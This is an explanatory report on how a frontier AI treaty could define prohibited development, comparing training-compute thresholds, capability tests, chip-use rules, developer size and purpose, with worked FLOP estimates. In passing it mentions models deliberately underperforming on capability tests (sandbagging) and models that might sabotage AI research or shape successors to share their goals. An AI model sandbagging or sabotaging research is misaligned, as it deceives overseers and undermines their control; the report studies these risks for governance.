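# Defining prohibited frontier AI development when capability comes from fine-tuning, distillation, inference and agent scaffolds

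## How AI capability is produced and what proposed treaties would ban

A treaty on frontier AI would commit states to stop or slow the building of AI systems more capable than the best ones now in use. No such treaty is in force. Most proposals would forbid states to carry out, or allow on their territory, any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a complete draft treaty of this kind, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. A limit on the size of training runs works well if capability comes almost entirely from very large runs. But developers can also improve a model after its large run is over, or start from someone else's model, and they have gained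 a great deal of capability in these ways since late 2024.

### From first training run to working agent

AI computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so calculating 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 takes two, a multiplication and an addition. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying inputs by those parameters and adding up the results, billions of times for each word of output. Nvidia's H100, the chip MIRI uses as its yardstick, performs up to 990 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s). At full speed, a single H100 would take about 32 years to perform a total of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold above which MIRI's draft would ban a training run.

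DeepSeek-R1 is a convenient model to follow through the stages because DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind it, published its parameters and an account of how its engineers made it. It began in 2024 as a base model called V3. In pretraining, engineers start with random parameters and a large body of text, here nearly 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words). The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, calculates how to change each parameter to make that token more likely, and adjusts them all slightly. Repeating this many times produces a model with broad knowledge of language, facts and code, which is good at continuing a document but not yet much use as an assistant. Scher and colleagues put V3's training at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek priced it at about $5.6 million in rented chip time,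 excluding earlier experiments. Other training runs have been larger. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, from May 2026, puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025.

Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining on far less text, which is carefully chosen, such as questions paired with good answers or step-by-step solutions. The parameters move only slightly, but the model's behaviour can change a lot. DeepSeek spent some 5,000 chip-hours, or roughly $10,000, turning the V3 base into a chat model with fine-tuning and a round of reinforcement learning. The whole project took about 2.8 million chip-hours.

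DeepSeek made R1 by training the same base model with a longer period of reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a maths or programming problem, without a model answer to copy. A checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts. DeepSeek put the cost of this stage at about $294,000, a twentieth of the cost of pretraining. R1 solved 80% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, compared with 39% for the chat version of V3.

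DeepSeek then had R1 write about 800,000 sample answers and fine-tuned several smaller open models on them, which gave those models some of R1's reasoning ability. This method, called distillation, trains a student model on a teacher model's output, so the student's developer doesn't have to pay for the teacher's training.

After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the computation spent on running the model is called inference. As a rule of thumb, each token takes two operations per parameter in use. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so a long answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 7 × 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 at full speed can do in under a second. But a user can ask the same question ten thousand times and keep the best reply.

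An agent scaffold is ordinary software that runs a model in a loop. It gives the model a goal, checks the reply for commands such as searching the web or running a test, carries them out, and adds the results to the model's next input. It can also keep notes between sessions or split a job among several copies of the model. None of this changes the model's parameters. Building a scaffold takes programmers' time, and running it increases the inference bill.

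### Why drafters fixed on the first stage

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do rather than how much computation is used to train it. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and a ban that applies only afterwards comes too late, so they limit computation as the remaining proxy. It was a good proxy for some years, because advances in AI came mainly from developers using more computation in training.

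Inspectors can also look for frontier training, because it needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips that few companies can make. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. The 2023 American executive order on AI and the European Union's 2024 AI Act had already used training computation to trigger reporting and safety duties, though not a ban.

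Treaty drafters lost little by counting only pretraining compute when post-training used so little. V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, about 0.2% of its total. Then in September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of the "reasoning models". OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make the model write out a long chain of working before it answered, and reported that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. R1 followed within months. Developers could now improve a model through more reinforcement learning or more time per answer, with little need for a bigger pretraining run. R1's cost showed that the reinforcement learning could be cheap for anyone who already had a good base model.

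Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite OpenAI's o-series as an early sign that large-scale training may matter less. They consider innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning a major risk to their proposed agreement, and say these might arrive with little warning. They judge that the agreement would probably suffice if states adopted it soon.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft is one institute's proposal from November 2025, and no government has taken it up. The draft says that the political will for it does not exist and describes many of its numbers as guesses.

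Its aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define operationally as an AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a thing, parties would also give up activities that "materially advance toward" it. People could go on using today's AI. New training would face three limits:

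| Limit | Training computation | What applies above it | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Declaration, approval and oversight | About a week |
| Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | About ten weeks |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on any training run | About two years |

Scher and colleagues calculated the first and last times, using what they call realistic but optimistic assumptions about chip utilization. The middle time is scaled in proportion. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run that reaches the Strict Threshold would cost about $560,000 on those assumptions, or closer to $2 million at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3. The threshold would have prohibited V3, which used about three times the compute it allows.

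The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, which includes pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Running a model or wrapping software around it changes no parameters, so neither counts towards any of the three limits. For a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to hand over code, data and a FLOP estimate, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

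Parties would enforce this by controlling chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025), move it into a declared facility and open it to monitoring. New chips would be monitored from the factory onwards. The limit is 16 because, as the table shows, a hidden cluster of that size could exceed the Monitored Threshold in about a week but would need years to reach the Strict Threshold.

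The draft's most unusual feature is that it also restricts research, which MIRI says it regrets needing to do. MIRI relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run just under 10^24 FLOP two years after signature could do what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, without breaking the rule. The restricted subjects include more efficient chips, training spread over many sites, and methods that sharply raise general capability or cut the computation it takes. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would still be allowed.

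The top body would be an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, that decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under it would run the monitoring and adjust the definitions, subject to either country's veto. If a state or group persisted in trying to build superintelligence, parties could impose sanctions, conduct cyber operations and, as a last resort, launch military strikes.

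All of this assumes that the ban takes effect before anyone builds a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues write that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI development, states would have to control inference as well as training, and use more invasive measures than those in their draft. Ten months after they published, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a treaty signed now would start from a worse position than the one MIRI drafted for.

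### The politics of 2026

Amodei's essay came out of a few months of public debate over the pace of AI development. In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Amodei called for a slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed within hours. Critics replied that a slowdown would suit Anthropic's market position.

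Amodei's proposed limits are very different from MIRI's. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would first give outside evaluators employee-level access. Democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and later try to bring in authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists his international options from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow, plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then testing before release, then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

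Amodei put numbers on the speed limit on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists it among five principles for legislation and argues that a pause in AI development is both infeasible and undesirable. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the 14 days are so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. For someone drafting a prohibition, the trigger for the wait is at least as interesting as its length, because it depends on what a company does with a finished model, which MIRI's thresholds do not cover.

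President Trump has resisted binding rules. On 29 September he had six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation with outside evaluators and board oversight. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", which makes it slightly harder to define what a treaty banning superintelligence would cover.

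The US and China have held talks on AI, but none of the accounts cited here mentions a limit on training. At a summit in September, they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue due in November, but made no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI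 at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but that report remains unconfirmed.

### Four projects

Suppose a treaty like the one MIRI proposed is in force, and its inspectors are reviewing four projects, none of which involves a large pretraining run.

1. A start-up downloads an open-weight model that is older than the treaty and spends 8 × 10^22 FLOP on reinforcement learning, to make it better at designing AI experiments.
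2. A university group has a permitted model write ten million worked solutions and trains a small new model on them, using 9 × 10^21 FLOP.
3. A cloud company changes nothing in a permitted model. It sets 20,000 H100s in a declared data centre to work for a month on a few hard problems, generating attempts and keeping those that pass a check. With the chips at half speed that is about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, some 26 times the Strict Threshold, and all of it is inference.
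4. Five programmers who own no AI chips write a scaffold that lets several hundred rented copies of a permitted model divide up a research project, share notes and correct one another's work.

Each team ends up with a system that can do things no permitted model could do before. Which of the four should be illegal?

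## Choosing what the line should measure

MIRI's draft would not ban any of the four projects outright. The start-up's 8 × 10^22 FLOP falls between the Monitored and Post-training Thresholds, so it would need approval from inspectors, who could refuse. The university group stays just under 10^22 FLOP and needs no approval. The cloud company and the five programmers change no parameters, so the training limits don't apply to them, though the draft's restrictions on research might apply.

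Those answers follow from MIRI's choice to measure training computation. Drafters could instead base the line on what a model can do, how a company uses its chips, how big the company is, or what the work is for. They can compare these measures by asking whether inspectors can apply the rule before a dangerous model exists, whether a rival state can verify it, whether it covers fine-tuning, distillation, inference and scaffolds, and how much harmless work it stops.

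### The case for training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of measuring training compute. Developers can estimate it before a run begins, from the model's design and the amount of data, and they already do so because large runs cost millions of dollars. A cloud provider can check how much computation a customer used without looking at the customer's code or data. Cheating is also difficult because, with a given set of methods, using less computation produces a weaker model. If the limit were on test scores instead, a developer could design a model that does badly on the test but keeps the ability. A high threshold wouldn't affect small organisations because they can't afford to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run.

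Heim and Koessler are cautious about linking training compute to danger. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss usually comes with more capability, and more capability usually brings more risk. Each of these correlations is loose, so the overall link between compute and risk is looser still, and Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a threshold only as a first filter to select models for testing, then base the developer's obligations on the test results. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives thresholds the same limited role. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final requirements. MIRI, by contrast, would use compute as the basis for a ban, which is about the most final requirement possible.

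MIRI uses compute anyway because testing a model after training may be too late. This is a strong reason if the danger is superintelligence, which might be impossible to contain by then. It is weaker for lesser dangers, such as hacking ability, because a government could still restrict access to the finished model.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. The usual forecasting tool is a scaling law, a curve fitted to past training runs that relates pretraining compute to loss. In a post explaining its thresholds, MIRI gives two reasons why such a curve can't predict how much compute is dangerous. Loss doesn't directly measure what a model can do, so a forecaster would have to link it to some real ability, and it's doubtful that benchmark scores provide that link. The curve also holds only while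 algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly. If a treaty succeeded in freezing research, better forecasts might become possible.

Until then, MIRI describes its numbers as a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins, and that illegal research after that date won't make it possible with 10^22 FLOP, below which nobody would monitor training. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake hard. It also thinks frontier models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. When it wrote, AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

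MIRI set the Strict Threshold at 10^24 FLOP, below the frontier, partly because it expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and better methods would make a run of that size more powerful by then. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much computation. MIRI set the Monitored Threshold high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

These are reasons for choosing a low number, but not this particular one, since the fog argument supports 10^23 just as well. MIRI more or less accepts this, saying that it isn't tied to the values and expects negotiators to revisit them. The values also depend on the limit's purpose. Someone who wanted to protect jobs might set the limit so low that nobody could ever beat today's models, whereas MIRI stays below the frontier only because it doesn't know how far beyond the frontier the danger starts.

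Readers of the post objected that a ban would be very hard to enforce if superintelligence took only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. One concluded that planners should look for a strategy that doesn't depend on enforcing a ban. Readers also warned of political resistance, because 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. Those laws only impose duties on developers above their thresholds, so the gap in strictness is even wider than the difference in FLOP.

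### A thousandfold disagreement

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them, all from 2025, specify a limit on training: MIRI's draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Rule for post-training | Licence or monitoring above |
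|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | None | 10^25 FLOP |

Only MIRI's draft sets a strict limit on post-training. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, but they don't specify an amount of computation. Their proposal and Aguirre's also cap the processing speed of computing clusters.

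The proposals with a limit of 10^27 FLOP would leave developers a lot of room. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size costs about $700 million, and in 2024 they classed anything above 10^26 as beyond the frontier. But a high limit is easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that enforcement gets more expensive as the threshold falls, because more people can afford to break it, and that hidden sites become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Under the chip utilisation assumptions in MIRI's draft, 10,000 hidden H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day but would need over three years to reach 10^27. MIRI recognised that a lower limit is harder to monitor but gave this little weight.

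### Where training compute misleads

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These examples somewhat overstate her case because they compare models by parameter count, and a developer can use a great deal of training compute on a small model by training it on more text.

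Her examples of loopholes are more troubling. The 2023 American executive order set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences just under half of the training data. The threshold also applied to xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that exceeded it by a factor of six but posed no clear new danger.

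Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' limited role. Existing laws mostly use them to decide which developers must report and test, so a mistake does modest harm. MIRI can't use that defence because its threshold decides what may exist.

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a moving one. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of models on an index that combines several measures. This suits inspection because it gives inspectors a steady workload and keeps up with the field, but it would make a poor ban. The line would rise whenever all developers advanced together, and the top tenth of models would still be illegal even if progress stopped and every model were harmless.

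Capability gained outside pretraining is a bigger problem for a treaty. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute. They argue that scaling laws describe only pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute, and that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. They recognize that improvements after pretraining could be worth as much as five to twenty times more training compute, and suggest lowering the threshold by a factor of about ten to allow for future improvements. But they don't expect such improvements to let a model skip generations.

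Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and maths. It would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The governor vetoed the bill in the same month that o1-mini was released. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that post-training used 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, and many expected that share to grow.

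MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem by counting post-training. It also counts the compute used to train a distilled student, but that can be very small next to what the teacher's developer used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats distillation and extra inference as ways to get round training thresholds altogether. A drafter could add inference to the total, but the same parameters would then be legal in one data centre and illegal in another. As *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, the threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

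A fixed threshold also blocks more harmless work over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that, without a ban, 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. Many would presumably be safe. MIRI's draft lets the technical body approve exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars, even above the Strict Threshold, but other harmless models would remain prohibited. Hooker notes that multilingual models need extra computation for each language, so a single threshold most restricts developers who serve the most languages.

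### Measured capability

A limit on capability would apply to a dangerous system however its makers produced it, and would not restrict large, harmless models. But a model's capabilities are hard to measure, even after training, and Heim and Koessler describe several problems with the tests. A test can show that a model has an ability, but it is very hard to show that a model lacks one. Slightly rewording a question can change the result a lot. Developers can choose tests that suit them, and a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

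The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A reasoning model may stay under the limit when given one minute per question but exceed it when given an hour. Inspectors who clear a model in March also can't test it with a scaffold written in June. A capability limit therefore covers all four routes only if inspectors keep retesting, and a permitted model could become illegal because someone else wrote a better scaffold for it.

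Rival states would find the measurements hard to verify. Their inspectors would need access to the model and might need to repeat the tests themselves. Published scores could also reveal a company's progress on algorithms.

Some AI companies use a hybrid measure called effective compute, which is the amount of computation a model would have needed under older methods. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given score, a run that uses 10^24 FLOP with that method counts as 2 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using the measure for now, because experts don't agree on which score to use or when to measure it, and the figure is still available only after training.

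The EU's AI Act includes a capability test, which defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, so regulators can start with a number they can check. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could order a developer to pause an approved run within the permitted range if monitoring found worrying abilities.

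### How developers use their chips

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed four ways to slow frontier companies. They wrote mainly about American regulation but think the ideas are promising for international use with some changes.

The simplest option from Lifland and colleagues is a temporary pause. Companies could use 100% of their computing power to run existing models for customers (external inference), which would leave none for training. The researchers see this as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume.

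After that, they would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on external inference and 25% on transparent safety research. Deciding whether research improves safety or capability is notoriously difficult, so auditors would only check that the company published all the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. If a company used this share to advance capabilities, that work would be public. The government would also track capabilities with a combined index of benchmarks and adjust the percentages.

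This leaves at most 5% for everything else, and how much compute that is depends on the size of the company. A company with a million H100s would have 50,000 chips left. At the utilisation MIRI assumes, they could do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP of training a month, over a hundred times the Strict Threshold. A percentage limit slows a company relative to what it could otherwise do, but it does not set a ceiling on the model the company ends up with.

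Instead of these percentages, Lifland and colleagues suggest capping the capability of models that companies use to automate AI research. Their best guess is to permit only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback from one model to the next and delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days has the same trigger but is much shorter.

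Lifland and colleagues would ideally cap risk itself, with independent assessors estimating how much danger each company creates. Their illustrative limit is less than 1% existential risk per month, where existential risk means human extinction or something comparably final. One company that stayed at 1% all year would run a risk of about 11%, and Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. A risk cap would let companies advance when they had strong evidence of safety, and would give them a reason to prefer safer methods. Lifland and colleagues admit that it needs more preparation, and that its reliance on subjective estimates makes it more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

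The percentages do little to limit inference and scaffolds. The cloud company's month-long job would use up part of its 5% if the company ran it for itself, but would count towards the 70% if a customer ordered it. The five programmers' use would also count towards the 70%, because they are customers. The nine-month rule does better, because it applies to AI research with a recent model, whatever the scaffold or amount of inference. The start-up would have to wait nine months before using its new model to design experiments. But auditors would need to be able to recognise AI research in a company's logs, and a rival state would want its own people among the auditors.

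### The developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies, perhaps any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. They compare the approach to financial regulation, where risky products change quickly and governments supervise the institutions that sell them. The rules could cover everything a company does, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by its own staff.

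Regulators would know which companies the rules covered before anyone trained a new model. They would also no longer have to argue about which route had produced a capability, because a large developer would have the same duties whether it relied on pretraining, reinforcement learning or scaffolds. Small firms and universities would be exempt.

That freedom is a problem for a treaty. Three of the four projects belong to a start-up, a university group and five programmers, and a spending test would miss all three. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a law that helps governments learn about risks from the leading companies, which is a reasonable aim for domestic regulation, but a ban has to work against the people most likely to evade it. A state could split a secret programme among several small companies or put it in a military budget, and a rival would have to trust the accounts.

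### A ban by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows how a treaty can prohibit something without measuring it. It defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their ingredients, except where a state intends them for permitted purposes and holds types and quantities that fit those purposes. For example, chlorine is legal for treating water but not for filling shells. The convention also lists particular chemicals for declaration and inspection, but the ban extends beyond the list, so inventing a new poison doesn't get around it.

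An equivalent rule for AI would prohibit any work intended to produce superintelligence. It would cover all four routes, and any that nobody has thought of yet, without restricting medical research. Inspectors could act before a model existed if they could prove the intention.

Intent would be harder to prove for AI than for chemical weapons. A warehouse full of nerve-agent ingredients has few innocent explanations, whereas the same training run can produce a better coding assistant and a better AI researcher. Companies might also build a superintelligence without meaning to. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues point out that such wording doesn't stop anyone from making the weapon by accident, so their draft also forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence.

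Under the draft, the parties must presume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation was aiming at superintelligence. They therefore don't have to argue about motives, but only where a training limit applies. For the cloud company and the programmers, inspectors would still have to show that the work materially advanced towards superintelligence, and nobody knows how to measure that.

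### Combining the lines

| What the rule measures | Usable before the model exists? | Can a rival verify it? | Routes covered | Harmless work it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, at sites it knows about | Fine-tuning if counted; distillation in part | Any large run without an exemption |
| Capability | No | Only with access to the model | All four, with constant retesting | Little |
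| Use of chips | Yes | Only with auditors inside the company | Mainly work inside the company, or AI research | Some ordinary research |
| Size of developer | Yes | Only if the accounts are honest | All four, at large firms only | Little outside those firms |
| Purpose | Yes, with proof of intent | Rarely | All four | Little, if inspectors judge intent correctly |

Most existing laws combine measures, and what they cover depends on whether they join them with "and" or "or". The final version of SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP *and* that compute cost at least $100 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, finds that American bills often pair a high compute threshold with a test of cost or revenue. Joining tests with "and" protects small companies by narrowing the law. For one measure to cover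 another's gaps, a treaty has to join them with "or". The EU's rules come closer to this, because regulators can designate a smaller model if they think it poses a systemic risk. They could designate a powerful distilled model, for example, once they knew about it.

Adding capability tests to a compute limit requires skilled testers, and governments may not have enough of them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds partly because they may be the only workable proxy until governments can do high-quality evaluations. It also notes that if a registration rule covers too much, some companies have to do a little extra paperwork. A ban with the same flaw would stop them from developing the model.

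Tests that can only tighten the limit are easier to agree on than tests that can also relax it, but they block some models that would have turned out to be safe. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that an international body would find it harder to approve further progress than to halt it, because countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets to judge whether the next step was safe. MIRI's draft mostly uses tests to tighten the limit. Inspectors can pause a run below the threshold, but a good safety result doesn't entitle anyone to exceed it.

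A rule on AI research, such as the nine-month wait, would cover inference and scaffolds where they could do most to speed up AI development. It would also be intrusive, because auditors would have to read what a company's researchers were asking its models to do, whereas inspectors checking a compute limit need to know how many chips ran and for how long. A drafter could limit the intrusion by applying the rule only to large developers, which Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test could help identify.

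For a treaty between rivals, the main prohibition should still be based on training compute, since it is the only one of the five measures that both sides can apply in advance and verify without trusting each other. The additions would let inspectors pause the start-up's run if the model's abilities worried them. Inspectors could also test the university's student model after training and restrict it if it proved dangerous. The cloud company would have to keep its newest models from being used for AI research. None of these rules would cover the five programmers, who own no chips, spend little and train nothing. To stop them, a treaty would need either a ban based on a purpose that inspectors could prove, or duties on the company that rents them the model.

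## Counting the computation behind a model

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is of little use to two rival governments unless their inspectors reach roughly the same total for the same project. Their totals can differ because they estimate the amount of computation differently or because they count different work.

### Estimating a single run

The usual estimate of training computation from a model's design is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, running the model takes two operations per parameter, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes roughly four more.

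Suppose a company trains a model called Alder, with 30 billion parameters, on 5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 10% below MIRI's Strict Threshold.

Inspectors can also estimate the computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Alder took 30 days on 1,024 H100s, or about 737,000 chip-hours. At peak speed, that would be 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

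| Inspectors' assumption | Estimate for Alder | Under a limit of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, 35% utilisation | 9.2 × 10^23 | Legal |
| 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 1.05 × 10^24 | Illegal |
| 16-bit arithmetic, 50% utilisation | 1.3 × 10^24 | Illegal |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 2.1 × 10^24 | Illegal |

All four assumptions are plausible. DeepSeek's 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 imply that training used about 33% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, if they were as fast as H100s. The last row is double the second because an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

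Two inspectors can get different totals without either making a mistake, because they may treat repeated calculations differently. Engineers who are short of memory often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them adds two operations per parameter per token, so Alder's chips would perform 1.2 × 10^24 operations to produce the same model. MIRI's draft bases FLOP on the number of operations "done", which suggests that the repeats count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would also count them, because developers could use any exclusion to hide work. But the repeats don't improve the model, and counting them would let companies with more memory train a larger model under the same limit. For a limit meant to track capability, the official count should probably come from the design formula, with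 the hardware estimate as a check.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters. With V3's 37 billion active parameters and nearly 15 trillion tokens, it gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure Scher and colleagues use. Using all 671 billion of V3's parameters would inflate the estimate eighteenfold.

Inspectors who have both estimates can more easily spot odd declarations. The European Commission (2025) includes worked examples in its guidelines on general-purpose models. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, one example is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100s and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That implies utilisation of about 50%, which is reasonable. But by the design formula, a model that small would need about 108 trillion tokens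 to use that much computation, seven times as many as V3. An inspector who received those figures should ask what else the chips were used for.

Sometimes a company's records won't be good enough for either estimate. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total use of a cluster is an upper bound on any single job. A treaty could therefore treat all of a company's computation as one run until the company shows otherwise.

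### Per run or cumulative

MIRI's draft applies its limits to each run separately. After pretraining Alder, the company could carry out three successive post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Inspectors would have to consent to each run and could refuse, but no rule in the draft adds the runs together. A cumulative limit would add each new run to all the computation already used on the same parameters.

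The per-run rule is easier to apply because inspectors only need to know about the run they are inspecting. A cumulative count requires a model's history, and Casper and colleagues note that the records behind open models and datasets are often inconsistent. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many with openly released parameters. If a cumulative rule counted all their past training, even a few more minutes of training would be illegal. The draft therefore gives models older than the treaty a separate allowance of 10^23 FLOP per run.

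A drafter can keep that allowance and make it cumulative from the day the treaty takes effect. The total would follow each model's line of descent, so if ten companies each modified the same open model, each new version would have its own total. The start-up that used 8 × 10^22 FLOP on an older model would have 2 × 10^22 FLOP left for that version.

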